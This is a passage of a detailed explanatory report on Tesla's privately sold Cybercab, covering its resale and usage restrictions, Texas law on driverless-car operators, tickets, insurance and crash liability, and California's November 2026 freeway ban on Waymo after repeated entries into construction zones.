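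Moving to another state causes the same problem. The car will "seemingly be unusable" outside the Robotaxi cities, according to *Tesla Opens Cybercab Orders To Private Buyers, With Prices Starting At $29,990* (Anderson, 2026). Someone moving from Austin to Miami could ship the car and hope that Tesla had opened Miami to private Cybercabs. Someone moving to Denver could store the car and cancel the subscription, or ask permission to sell it. Brownlee, the reviewer who ordered a car after his bet with Musk, lives in New Jersey, outside the operating area.

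An owner who wants to sell after two years must first find out whether Tesla will buy the car or approve another buyer. Tesla's buyback price is not public, but its 2023 contract for the Cybertruck pickup set the price at what the buyer had paid, less 25 cents a mile and deductions for wear and repairs. On that formula, Tesla would pay $23,990 for a Cybercab with 24,000 miles, before the other deductions. The owner would also have made 23 subscription payments totaling $6,877, so the car would have cost $12,877 over two years, or about $537 a month, before charging and insurance. If Tesla neither bought the car nor let anyone else buy it, the cost would be $36,867, or about $1,536 a month.

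If the owner dies, the car becomes part of the estate. Courts often read a general ban on "transfer" as excluding transfers that happen automatically by law, such as those at death, so the heir would probably get the car without owing a penalty. To use it, the heir would need a subscription and a home in an eligible area, and they would still need Tesla's permission to sell it.

Finally, Tesla could end the service. Without a subscription, the car cannot even use the 2-mile-an-hour mode. Tesla is unlikely to shut down the whole network while it runs its own fleet, but it could stop supporting private cars or leave a city. The recall law would not help, because it applies only to safety defects and breaches of federal standards. The owner would have to rely on the contract, the warranty or state consumer law.

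### Earlier limits on resale

Carmakers have restricted resale before, mostly for scarce and expensive models. In 2017, Ford required buyers of its GT, a supercar that cost around $450,000, to keep it for two years. The wrestler and actor John Cena sold his within weeks. Ford sued him, and in 2018 they settled for an undisclosed sum that Ford said would go to charity.

In November 2023, Tesla set a one-year limit on reselling the Cybertruck. An owner who wanted to sell sooner had to offer the truck to Tesla first and, if Tesla declined, get its written consent to sell to someone else. The penalty for breaking these terms was $50,000 or the value the seller received, whichever was greater (Fortune, 2023). Tesla could also ask a court to block the sale, and it could refuse to sell the person any more vehicles (Teslarati).

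Tesla removed the clause within days, Fortune reported. It then restored the clause for buyers of the first, limited Foundation Series trucks, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Cybertruck's $50,000 No-Resale Clause Returns*, and dropped it again in 2024. In 2026 it imposed a similar restriction on the last 350 Model S and Model X cars, which cost $159,420 each.

The Cybercab terms differ from these in a few ways. The limits on the Ford GT and the Cybertruck had end dates, while published accounts of the Cybercab contract give none. The $50,000 penalty was about 31 percent of the price of the last Model S and Model X, but it is about 167 percent of the Cybercab's price. Buyers of the earlier cars could drive wherever they liked and lend the car to a friend. The biggest difference is that Tesla can stop a Cybercab from moving without going to court first, whereas Ford had to sue Cena.

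### How far courts enforce such terms

American courts usually enforce standard contracts that consumers have accepted, even if the consumers did not read them. A judge can strike out a term as unconscionable, which broadly means that the buyer had no real choice and the term is grossly one-sided. A Cybercab buyer would struggle to show a lack of choice, since plenty of other cars are for sale. Arbitration clauses are especially hard to escape because a federal law generally requires courts to enforce them.

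The penalty is more open to legal challenge. Under the Uniform Commercial Code's rule for sales of goods, which Texas and nearly every other state have adopted, a contract may set damages in advance only if the amount is reasonable in light of the harm that a breach was expected to cause or did cause. An unreasonably large sum is void as a penalty. Tesla would have a decent argument against someone who resold a scarce new Cybercab for $80,000 in its first month, but a much weaker one against an owner who sold a five-year-old car for $10,000, unless it could show a serious loss from not knowing who had the car.

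Courts have also long been wary of sellers who try to control goods after selling them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), a dispute over printer cartridges, the US Supreme Court held that a company cannot use patent law to restrict a product it has sold. The company can still sue its own customer for breach of contract. A contract generally binds only the people who agreed to it, so someone who bought a Cybercab from its owner without knowing about the restriction would probably not owe Tesla $50,000. In 2018, an Indiana judge refused Ford's request to stop the auction of another GT, which sold for well over $1 million.

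A victory of this kind would help a Cybercab buyer less, because the car's next owner would need a subscription from Tesla, while the GT's new owner could just drive it away. Companies also commonly license software instead of selling it, which gives Tesla a stronger basis for controlling the driving system than for controlling the car itself.

Remote disabling has a precedent in car lending, where some lenders install devices that keep a car from starting after the borrower misses payments. States regulate these devices differently. Unlike these lenders, Tesla has no financial claim on a Cybercab that the buyer has paid for in full. A court would be more likely to accept Tesla cutting off an owner who had stopped paying for the service than disabling a paid-off car to punish a resale. In either case, the owner might spend months without the car before getting a ruling.

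The Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a federal law, gives owners limited protection over repairs. It generally stops a company from making its warranty depend on the customer using a particular brand of part or service, unless the company provides that part or service free. The law may not protect an owner who buys wheels elsewhere, because Tesla could argue that it is suspending a subscription without changing the warranty.

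### Whether this is ownership

Klender, of the Tesla-focused site Teslarati, concluded that the restrictions "redefine" what owning the car means. iMagazine was harsher, calling the car a leash on wheels and arguing that the customer really buys the right to pay a monthly fee on strictly controlled terms. In *Tesla wants to sell you a car you can't drive*, the car reviewer Lauren Fix (2026) asks what happens to personal freedom once owners no longer control the vehicle.

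A Cybercab buyer's control over the car is much like that of someone leasing one. Car leases commonly forbid modifications and commercial use, and someone who leases a car cannot sell it. But the Cybercab buyer takes on more financial risk. Someone with an ordinary lease can return the car at the end of the term, and the leasing company bears the risk of what it is then worth. The Cybercab buyer pays the full price and bears the loss if the car becomes worthless. In return, the buyer has no fixed return date and can keep the car for as long as Tesla supports it.

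Pilot customers are paying the full price, and the published accounts mention no promise to relax the terms. Tesla's defenders can reasonably reply that the pilot is small and that the company may relax the terms later, as it did twice with the Cybertruck. Even so, a guaranteed buyback would have been a fairer way to run the pilot.

Safety justifies some terms better than others. Tesla designed the driving system and has to answer to NHTSA for its defects, so it has good reason to keep the car on roads where it believes the system works, and to stop a car that someone has tampered with or failed to maintain. Owners cannot judge whether the software can handle an unfamiliar road. Safety does little to justify the lending rule, since Tesla's own Cybercabs carry strangers all day with no owner on board. It also doesn't explain why Tesla needs a veto over resale, when it could require the next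 owner to register and accept the same safety terms.

Maintenance costs make the commercial restriction easier to understand. At the earlier estimate of 5 cents a mile, tires and upkeep for a car used as a taxi for 50,000 miles a year would cost Tesla about $208 a month, roughly four times as much as for an ordinary owner. That would leave $91 of the $299 fee for software, data, towing and remote support. Tesla could charge owners who use their cars as taxis by the mile, but a flat fee works only if owners' mileage stays moderate.

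Tesla also has a problem with resellers. Early Cybertrucks sold for as much as $200,000 to $350,000, according to Electrek, and the first privately owned Cybercabs could also attract collectors. If Tesla wants to learn how people live with the car, it needs buyers who will use it. But a one-year limit would deal with most quick resales, because the premium should shrink as Tesla builds more cars. It is much harder to justify a restriction that still applies when the car is five years old and worth a fraction of its original price.

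## Who answers for a privately owned Cybercab in Texas

A Cybercab buyer keeps most of an owner's legal duties despite giving up much of the control over the car. In Texas, the buyer receives the car's traffic tickets, must insure it and may be sued after a crash, even though Tesla's software does the driving. Muller lists crash liability and government regulation among the unanswered questions about private Cybercabs. Texas law settles much of the regulatory question but leaves many liability issues to the courts.

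The main rules are in sections 545.451 to 545.459 of the Texas Transportation Code. The legislature first passed rules for driverless cars in 2017. In 2025 it rewrote them and created a state authorization for companies. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles (TxDMV) then wrote detailed rules, which took effect on February 27, 2026, and companies had to comply from May 28.

### The operator and the traffic ticket

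Traffic law places its duties on a vehicle's operator, so a state that allows driverless cars has to decide who that is. In 2017, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2205* made the owner of the automated driving system the operator, solely for judging compliance with traffic law. The buyer of a private Cybercab owns the cameras and the computer but probably only licenses the software from Tesla, so under that wording each could have claimed that the other owned the system.

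Software cannot pay a fine, so Texas's 2025 law, *S.B. No. 2807*, separates the operator of a car from whoever gets the ticket. Under section 545.454(a), the driving system is the operator whenever it is engaged. Section 545.454(b) directs police to issue any ticket to the car's owner or, if the car is running under a state authorization, to the company that holds the authorization. If two Cybercabs with the same software made the same illegal turn, one under Tesla's authorization and the other privately owned and running without one, Tesla would be ticketed for the first and the private owner for the second.

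The 2025 law removed the words that made the ticketed person the operator, so an owner might still contest the ticket by arguing that someone or something else committed the offense. The argument is untested, and few people would pay a lawyer to try it over an ordinary traffic fine.

Under section 545.454(c), nobody in the car needs a driver's license while the system is engaged, so a blind person can legally ride alone in their own Cybercab. It is less certain that a drunk owner can. The driving system is the operator, which should protect the owner, but driving while intoxicated is an offense under the state's Penal Code, and Texas courts have interpreted "operating" a vehicle broadly for that offense.

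The law defines a human driver as a person "in" the vehicle who controls all or part of the driving. TxDMV confirmed in *Chapter 220. Automated Motor Vehicles* (2025), which contains its rules and replies to public comments, that a remote operator does not fit this definition. A Cybercab therefore has no human driver when Tesla's staff steer it from California. The driving system may also be disengaged at that point, in which case the law does not clearly identify an operator. An owner who moves the car with the on-screen emergency mode is a human driver, which may be why Tesla requires a license to use that mode.

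### Six conditions for every driverless car

Under section 545.455(b), a car may drive itself on a Texas road only if it meets six conditions:

- It can obey the state's traffic and motor vehicle laws.
- It has a recording device that the manufacturer installed.
- Its driving system complies with federal law, including the federal safety standards.
- It can bring itself to a stable stop if the driving system fails.
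- It has a Texas registration and title.
- It has at least the liability insurance that the law requires for its type and use.

In practice, a private owner can control only the last two. The others depend on how Tesla built the car, and an owner has no good way to check them.

Texas's own equipment rules do not require the Cybercab to have mirrors or pedals. In 2021, the Texas Legislature exempted cars that only a driving system will operate, on all trips, from state equipment rules that exist for a human driver and are irrelevant to software. The on-screen emergency mode slightly complicates this, but repositioning the car on a driveway probably does not count as a trip. Any problem in Texas with the missing controls would therefore come from the condition that the car comply with federal rules.

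### Whether private use needs state authorization

Under section 545.455(c), anyone who uses a driverless car to carry passengers or property "in furtherance of a commercial enterprise" needs authorization. A person riding to work or to a friend's house in their own Cybercab is not doing that, so on a plain reading they need no authorization.

TxDMV agrees in its public guide to the law, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, that "individually owned vehicles, operated for personal use, do not require an authorization." CMS's *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Texas, United States*, a guide for lawyers, likewise lists the authorization only among the extra requirements for commercial use.

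TxDMV went further in its *Senate Bill 2807 (89R) Law Enforcement Information Sheet* (2026), dated May 11, six months before Tesla offered the Cybercab to private buyers. It told police officers that none of the law's requirements or enforcement processes apply to personal use. That is too broad, because the six conditions in section 545.455(b) apply to any automated vehicle on a public road, whoever owns it, and a summary for police cannot change the statute. A privately owned Cybercab still needs a recording device and must comply with federal law.

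The plain reading, that private trips need no authorization, is very likely correct. The best argument against it is that Tesla is a commercial enterprise and charges the owner $299 a month for a service that consists mostly of driving them around, so every private trip furthers Tesla's business. But the same reasoning would apply to a company that sells fuel or repairs, which also profits from private trips. The argument also conflicts with TxDMV's stated position, though a court would not have to follow the department.

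It is harder to say whether owners who use the car for their own work need an authorization. A florist who sends bouquets to customers in a Cybercab is carrying property for a commercial enterprise, even if nobody pays separately for the ride. An estate agent who takes a client to see a house may likewise be carrying a passenger for a commercial enterprise. TxDMV's exception covers individually owned cars in personal use, so a company's car may fall outside it too. Operating commercially without an authorization is a Class B misdemeanor, punishable for an individual by up to 180 days in jail and a $2,000 fine, and each day counts as a separate offense.

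Tesla holds an authorization for its own service. The Miami Herald reported that an investor, James Stephenson, found the company listed in the state's system as an automated vehicle operator, at first with 42 Model Ys. Tesla has since registered Cybercabs too. It also needs a ride-hailing license from a different agency. Its subsidiary Tesla Robotaxi LLC obtained that license in August 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025).

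The table compares the rules for a private Cybercab with those for one of Tesla's taxis. The insurance amounts are the state's minimums. The taxi's minimum is higher because the 2025 law counts a driverless taxi as a ride-hailing driver for insurance purposes.

| | Private Cybercab in personal use | Tesla's Cybercab carrying a paying passenger |
|---|---|---|
| State authorization | Not required | Required |
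| Who gets a traffic ticket | The owner | Tesla |
| Plan for emergency crews | Not required | Required |
| TxDMV's power to suspend or restrict | None under this law | Yes, if the car is unsafe and endangers the public |
| Minimum liability insurance | $30,000 per injured person, $60,000 for all injuries in a crash, $25,000 for property | $1 million per crash |

The difference in enforcement between Tesla's taxis and private cars could matter more than the difference in paperwork. An authorization is easy to get. It is free and never expires, and the applicant acknowledges in writing that its cars meet the six conditions. TxDMV does not test how the cars drive, but it can restrict or suspend a company's authorization for a car whose operation has caused serious bodily injury or is likely to. If a software update made Cybercabs dangerous, TxDMV could do this for Tesla's taxis, but private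 cars running the same software would have no authorization to suspend. Police could write tickets and NHTSA could seek a recall, but the fastest remedy would be for Tesla to disable the cars itself.

Even for taxis, TxDMV's process favors the company. Before withdrawing a company's authorization, the department must give it a reasonable time to fix the problem. The company can then ask for a review and a hearing. If the hearing isn't held within 60 days of the department's final decision, the company automatically gets its authorization back.

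The boundary between private and commercial use will matter more if Tesla lets owners put their cars in its taxi network, which Elluswamy has suggested could happen in 2027. Texas law already allows a ride-hailing company to use driverless cars that it owns or that operate "under a contract with the company", and the legislature dropped the usual four-door requirement for them, which the two-door Cybercab could not meet. Tesla would presumably add each owner's car to its authorization. The owner would then be ticketed for the car's mistakes on private trips, and Tesla for those on paid trips. An officer could look up the car in the state's system, but would also need to know whether the trip was private or paid.

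### Police, firefighters and cities

A commercial operator must give the Texas Department of Public Safety a plan explaining to emergency crews how to reach a support specialist who is available whenever the car is in operation, how to move and tow the car, and how to tell whether the driving system is engaged. In Tesla's guide, the hazard lights show whether the system is engaged. The Autopian reports that they flash at about twice the normal speed when autonomous mode is disabled, but at the standard rate if someone is driving the car manually and no safety-critical event has occurred.

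Texas law doesn't require a plan for how emergency crews should handle a private Cybercab, as it does for Tesla's taxis. This should make little difference at first, because the private car is the same model and crews can follow the guide Tesla has already written. Access to a support specialist is a bigger concern, because Texas requires Tesla to have one available for its taxis, while a private owner's access to support depends on the subscription.

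After a crash, the duties are the same for both kinds of car. Section 545.457 requires the car, a person acting on its behalf, or any human driver to follow the state's ordinary collision rules, which include stopping, giving information and helping the injured. An owner on board can do most of this. If Tesla has allowed the car to travel without its owner, Tesla's support staff would probably have to act for the car.

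Texas cities have little authority over driverless cars. Section 545.452 prohibits them from imposing any regulation "related to the operation of an automated motor vehicle", and it prohibits state agencies from discriminating against driverless cars. Austin therefore cannot require a permit for private Cybercabs or ban them from a crowded entertainment district. The cars should still have to obey one-way streets and temporary closures that apply to all traffic. The City of Austin tells residents that state law overrides local authority over self-driving cars.

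Austin and Dallas both asked for more protection when TxDMV wrote its rules. Austin wanted companies to train local emergency crews before deployment, provide a 24-hour contact for keeping cars away from emergencies, and put an identifying sticker on each car. It also asked what crash and fleet data companies would have to report to cities. Dallas asked for companies' crash histories and for public information about approved operators. TxDMV adopted none of these proposals. It said this was mostly because the legislature had not given it the power. It did accept Austin's narrower point that a company must update its filing when it adds a car.

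These rules have a sensible purpose, which is to keep the technical requirements for a driverless car the same when it crosses from Austin into a suburb. But city employees usually deal with a stalled Cybercab, and Texas gives the city no power to demand what they need.

### What a federal finding would do in Texas

NHTSA's inquiry into the Cybercab's certification also matters under Texas law, because federal compliance is one of the six conditions. Texas law might keep a non-compliant Cybercab off the road, even though federal law lets owners keep using a recalled car.

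The condition is ambiguous in a way that would help Tesla. It requires a car to have "an automated driving system in compliance with applicable federal law", including the federal safety standards. Read literally, it applies only to the driving system. Tesla could argue that a missing brake pedal is a fault in the brakes or the cabin, and that no federal standard covers the driving system itself.

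The opposing argument is that Tesla's reading gives the reference to federal safety standards almost no effect. Courts generally try to avoid interpretations that make part of a law pointless. The legislature also knew in 2017 that federal standards covered equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and it is hard to see what else the reference was meant to cover. The opposing reading seems better, but the question is close enough that an owner can't safely assume either result.

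If a court adopted a federal finding of non-compliance, the finding would affect Tesla's taxis first. Tesla must acknowledge to the state that each car in its fleet meets the condition, and must update that statement within 30 days of a material change. TxDMV can also demand a current statement within five days. If Tesla could no longer truthfully provide one, the department could suspend its authorization immediately, without having to show that anyone was likely to get hurt.

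A private owner has filed no such statement, so nothing would happen automatically, but the car would violate section 545.455(b) each time it drove on a public road. The law's special criminal penalty applies only to unauthorized commercial use, so the state's default traffic fine of up to $200 would probably apply. Police are unlikely to stop Cybercabs over their federal paperwork. The risk to owners is greater after a crash, when an insurer or an injured person's lawyer would have a reason to raise the car's legal status.

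Texas could also relax its own rules. The Public Safety Commission may exempt driverless cars from a particular state traffic law if it finds no risk to public safety. Neither the commission nor the legislature can change the federal standards, but the legislature could remove or reword the state's condition when it next meets, in January 2027.

### Finding insurance

Tesla and Texas both require owners to buy their own insurance. In *State Requirements for Autonomous Vehicle Insurance*, a survey for Connecticut's legislature, Smith (2026) counted 38 states with laws that specifically address liability cover for operating or testing driverless cars. But a legal duty to have insurance does not guarantee that anyone will sell it, and PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that standard car policies don't usually cover the risks of self-driving.

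One insurer, Austin-based Roamly, has publicly offered a policy specifically for private Cybercabs. It announced the policy on November 18, five days after Tesla's invitation (Scott, 2026, *Roamly Targets Tesla*). The policy uses data from the car's own connection to Tesla, so the owner doesn't need to install an extra device. Customers who already insure another vehicle with Roamly can add a Cybercab without a new application. The company says it will sell the policy wherever Tesla sells the car, though availability may vary by state.

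Scott gives no price, liability limits or exclusions, and does not name the company that would pay claims. Those details matter more than usual because ordinary liability insurance pays when the policyholder is legally responsible for an accident, and a Cybercab owner may not be responsible for a mistake by Tesla's software. A useful policy would specify whether it also covers harm caused by the driving system. Roamly's chief insurance officer said the company built the product so owners "don't have to wait for the insurance market to catch up with the car".

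Tesla's own insurance business has won approval to operate in Texas, Teslarati reported, but Tesla has not announced that it will cover the Cybercab. Such a policy would be convenient but would create a conflict of interest. After a crash, an independent insurer can try to recover its money from Tesla by arguing that the software was defective. Tesla's own insurer would have much less reason to do so.

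### One crash, from ticket to lawsuit

Suppose a private Cybercab carrying its owner runs a red light in Austin and hits a cyclist, who has $150,000 in medical bills and lost wages. The owner has the minimum insurance.

The police issue the red-light ticket to the owner, because the car is not operating under an authorization. The contract might let the owner pass the fine on to Tesla, but the company's terms for its supervised software suggest it won't. Those terms make the customer responsible for all traffic violations, even when the software "is in use". That rule makes sense when a person is supposed to be watching the road, but much less in a car without a steering wheel.

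The cyclist would probably start with the owner's insurer. It owes at most $30,000 for one person's injuries, which leaves $120,000 unpaid, and it may refuse to pay anything by arguing that its customer did nothing wrong. In Texas, owning a car does not by itself make someone liable for another driver's negligence, so the cyclist would have to show that the owner was careless, perhaps by ignoring a warning about a dirty camera or skipping required maintenance. The ticket would not prove that, since the owner would have received it whether or not they were careless.

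If one of Tesla's taxis had hit the cyclist while carrying a passenger, at least $1 million of insurance would be available, even if the car, the software and the injury were identical.

The cyclist's main claim would therefore be against Tesla. CMS advises that the owner of a Level 4 car could be sued, that the software's creator likely could be too, and that courts will need to clarify the matter. A claim that Tesla designed the driving system badly would come under Texas product liability law, which generally requires the injured person to prove that a safer design was feasible and would probably have prevented the injury or made it much less likely. The cyclist could cite Waymo's cars, which have lidar and radar, as evidence that those sensors would have detected what Tesla's cameras missed, but would have to prove this for the particular crash. If the car detected both the cyclist and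 the red light but responded wrongly, extra sensors would not have helped, and the cyclist would have to show that better software was feasible.

Texas law presumes that a manufacturer is not liable for a design if the product met a mandatory federal safety standard that governed the risk in question. No federal standard governs how well a driving system responds to a red light, so the presumption should not help Tesla with this crash. It might help in a case about the brakes themselves, unless NHTSA had found that the Cybercab violated the brake standard.

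Proving any of this requires data from the car. CMS lists a court order and the owner's consent among the ways to obtain the recording device's data. Consent helps an owner who wants to show they did nothing wrong. But Reyes Law (2026), a Texas injury firm, points out that no state law sets how long a company must keep data from a driverless crash or gives victims a right to see it. The firm makes its living from such cases, but it is right about this gap in the law. A cyclist's lawyer would want to write to Tesla within days to demand that it preserve the data.

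If the case went to trial, the jury would divide responsibility by percentage. If it assigned 90 percent to Tesla for the software's error and 10 percent to the owner for ignoring the camera warning, the owner's share would be $15,000, which the insurance would cover. Under Texas law, a defendant who is more than 50 percent responsible is liable for the whole loss, so the cyclist could collect all $150,000 from Tesla, which could then seek the owner's share.

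Most crashes will never lead to a lawsuit over the driving software. Expert witnesses in such a case could easily cost more than $100,000, so nobody would bring one over $4,000 in bumper damage. The owner's insurer would usually settle a claim of that size and perhaps raise the owner's premium. The insurer could ask Tesla for reimbursement, but suing over a single small claim would rarely be worthwhile. Owners will therefore tend to pay for the software's minor mistakes through their premiums, while Tesla faces the lawsuits over serious ones.

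The cyclist never signed a contract with Tesla, so they can take the company to court. An injured owner who had not opted out of the contract's arbitration clause would probably have to take their claim to a private arbitrator instead.

### Florida

According to Reuters, Elluswamy has said that private Cybercabs will work without supervision everywhere the Robotaxi service does. That would include three Florida cities, though the contract does not guarantee unsupervised operation there.

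Florida's basic rule is similar to Texas's. Traffic law treats the engaged driving system as the operator, and a fully driverless car does not need a licensed person on board. But an owner may face more risk in Florida after a crash. For about a century, Florida courts have treated a car as a "dangerous instrumentality", so an owner who entrusts it to someone else can be liable for that person's negligent driving even if the owner was not careless. Courts developed the doctrine for human drivers. If they extended it to software, the injured cyclist could recover from a Florida owner without having to prove that the owner neglected a dirty camera.

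## Waymo stops its freeway rides, November 11 to 18

California has a stricter permit system for driverless cars than Texas, which authorizes companies largely on their own word. On Wednesday, November 11, 2026, two days before Tesla invited its first private buyers, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used that system to bar Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. Waymo suspended its commercial freeway rides in all its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The order became public only on November 17, six days after the nationwide pause began.

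According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, Waymo had opened freeways to riders in five of its 13 operating areas: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counts 15 metropolitan areas but lists the same five. The DMV has authority over only the Bay Area and Los Angeles County, and Waymo chose to stop freeway rides in the other three while it reviewed its cars' performance.

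Waymo continued its rides on city streets, which number more than half a million a week. Some riders faced longer trips, and others lost a route. In January, Waymo had begun driving passengers from San Francisco to the city's airport. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, reported that the suspension ended those trips for the second time in a year.

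### The construction zones and the traffic break

Waymo's cars had been driving into closed freeway lanes since the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains the company's account of the early cases. In Phoenix, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving, changed how it kept track of closures, and then lifted the restriction.

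On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into lanes where crews were working. Elliot Slade, a San Francisco resident, was probably in one of them. About five minutes into his trip on Highway 101, his car reached a construction zone, and "it went through the cones and then sped up straight away," he said in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car. Slade wrote on X that he felt "utterly helpless".

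Waymo stopped freeway rides nationwide and in June recalled the 3,871 fifth-generation driving systems that could use freeways without a driver. According to the filing, the cause was two faults that could occur together. The system sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards.

The new software was supposed to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also began identifying planned closures earlier and letting remote assistants do more for a car that had entered one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on June 25, while *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return in late July. Waymo may have driven without paying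 passengers in the weeks between.

On November 5, about 14 weeks after the fix went into public service, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Together with the cases in the recall filing, that makes at least 16 entries into freeway construction zones in seven months.

The other November incident happened on November 6, when the California Highway Patrol was running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco to clear debris. In a traffic break, patrol cars slow or stop the traffic behind them to leave an empty stretch of road ahead. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo approached the line of held traffic near John Daly Boulevard, edged toward an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo eventually settled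 back into its lane. Barmann, who watched the same footage, thought the car "just tried blasting past" two patrol cars. The Highway Patrol's account is closer to Potter's, but in both versions the officers had to physically block the car. They had no contact with Waymo before or afterward.

The June update improved the response to emergency vehicles, but according to the filing, this applies when a car detects that it may be in a construction zone. Officers clearing debris from an ordinary stretch of freeway might not trigger it. The Burlingame entries are therefore more serious evidence against Waymo's repair, because they repeated the problem it was meant to solve.

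### Why cones and police cars confuse the software

A driverless car usually gets its lanes from painted lines and, in Waymo's case, from a detailed map, but traffic cones override both. Road crews may set cones 100 feet apart on a freeway, which is more than six car lengths. A person treats a row of cones as a continuous barrier. Software has to learn to do the same, because the cones are small, separate objects with clear pavement between them.

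The system must then weigh that imagined wall against everything else on the road. If a truck drifts toward the car from the open lane, the car can avoid it by moving through a gap in the cones. Software that treats the closed lane as undesirable but not forbidden may rate that move as the safest choice. This would fit the recall filing's description of misplaced priorities, although Waymo has not published a reconstruction of any case.

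A traffic break is harder to recognize because there may be no cones or signs. A driver can often pass a slow car when the lane beside it is open, but during a traffic break the officer uses the patrol car's movements to signal drivers not to pass. Barmann wondered whether a Waymo recognizes the police only when their lights are flashing. Traffic breaks are also rare, so a company has fewer recordings for training and testing its software.

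These problems are worse at freeway speed. On a city street, a car that can't interpret the scene can stop and request help from a remote assistant. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 95 feet a second, so if an assistant needs ten seconds to understand the scene and answer, the car has traveled nearly a fifth of a mile. Stopping in a freeway lane to wait is also dangerous, because the drivers behind don't expect it.

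### The "imminent hazard" order

MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the California DMV restricted both the permit Waymo needs to carry the public and the one it needs to test cars with nobody at the wheel. The DMV said the freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment in them.

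Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the state's rules for driverless cars, the department normally gives a company 30 days' written notice before restricting a permit, even when it finds an "unreasonable risk" of an accident. It can act at once if it finds an imminent hazard. News reports do not name the clause the DMV used, but two provisions for commercial permits allow an immediate restriction on this ground. The legal blog Inside Global Tech lists a similar ground in the rules for testing permits.

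The rules also let the DMV impose limits short of a full suspension. It can limit the number of cars, the hours, the area or the types of road, or require a person in each car. Here it excluded freeways, though Waymo may still test on them with trained specialists behind the wheel and says it is doing so.

A company can request a hearing within five days of receiving an immediate restriction, and the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime. If Waymo received the order on the day it took effect, its deadline to request a hearing was November 16, the day before the public learned of the order. News coverage over the next two days mentioned no request.

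To get the restriction lifted, Waymo must give the DMV evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations they are likely to meet on the road. That is a broader test than proving it has fixed the fault behind the Burlingame entries. The DMV must lift the restriction once it is satisfied, but the rules set no deadline for its decision.

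### Waymo's defense and the state's case

Waymo said the construction zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries and called them "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. It said it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway rides. *Waymo suspends driverless freeway rides nationwide after California ban* (Sataua, 2026) contrasts the DMV's finding with Waymo's favorable overall crash record.

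Both the record and the finding could be right. Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025 and suspended them for about ten weeks from May, so its overall figures probably reflect mostly city driving. A company's cars could crash far less often than human drivers on ordinary streets and still endanger a road crew working behind cones. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a related objection to Sataua: Waymo keeps changing its cars and software, so miles driven by an older version may be weak evidence about the current one. The same point slightly favors Waymo, since the spring incidents happened on software it has replaced.

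The word "isolated" is harder to defend, because three cars made the same mistake at the same closure in November, as seven had on one day in May. Cars that run the same software are likely to repeat an error wherever the same conditions occur, so the number of cars that meet a closure the software misinterprets matters as much as how rare such closures are. The DMV's spokesperson emphasized the repetition in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, noting that the November incidents came after the restrictions and corrective actions that followed May 18.

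The public evidence does not show whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes more often than human drivers do, because it does not include how many freeway construction zones the cars passed correctly. The DMV still had good reason to act without that comparison. Waymo had already recalled its cars for this problem, the repair had not fully worked, and the people at greatest risk were workers on foot who had never agreed to take part in a trial. Stopping Waymo's freeway rides while letting its cars continue on other streets was a measured response.

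On November 18, neither Waymo nor the California DMV had a date for ending the suspension, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026). On its help page, Waymo listed freeway routes as paused and told riders to check their estimated arrival times. Given how long the earlier pause lasted, freeway rides were probably still suspended in early December, about three weeks after the order.

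### What this means for Tesla's cars

The order doesn't apply to Tesla. Tesla's software is different, so Waymo's mistakes are not evidence that a Cybercab would make the same ones. Tesla appears to have trained the Cybercab to follow hand signals and paths marked with cones, but no public test shows how well it does this at freeway speed.

It is also unclear how much Tesla's driverless cars use freeways. Tesla's service still had human supervisors in its cars in November 2025, when Waymo became the first US company to offer the public driverless freeway rides, according to eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides*. Tesla's plan for emergency crews and its Cybercab rider guide both cover freeway driving, which suggests that Tesla intends its cars to use freeways. The documents don't establish that Tesla regularly carries passengers on freeways without a driver,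 or that it will let private Cybercabs do so. If Tesla's cars have driven few freeway miles, we can learn very little from the absence of a similar scandal.

The recalled Waymo cars carried lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they still drove through rows of cones. This weakens the simple argument that extra sensors are enough to make a self-driving car safe. Better sensors can help a car detect a cone in the dark, but its software has to work out what the cone means. Tesla can fairly use that point to defend its reliance on software, though it still has to solve the same problem.

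TxDMV is the nearest Texas counterpart to California's DMV, but it could not usually act against Tesla's taxis as quickly. In a case like the one in Burlingame, where nobody was hurt, it would also have to find that serious injury was likely. Waymo chose to leave Austin's freeways in November without an order from any Texas regulator.

The two states also differ on privately owned cars. If the California DMV restricts a company's permit, the company must notify every owner of an affected car and disable the restricted feature until the DMV is satisfied. It must also tell buyers before the sale that their use of the car depends on the company's permit. In Texas, an order against Tesla's taxis would not automatically apply to private Cybercabs, so Tesla would have to decide whether to keep those off the freeway too.

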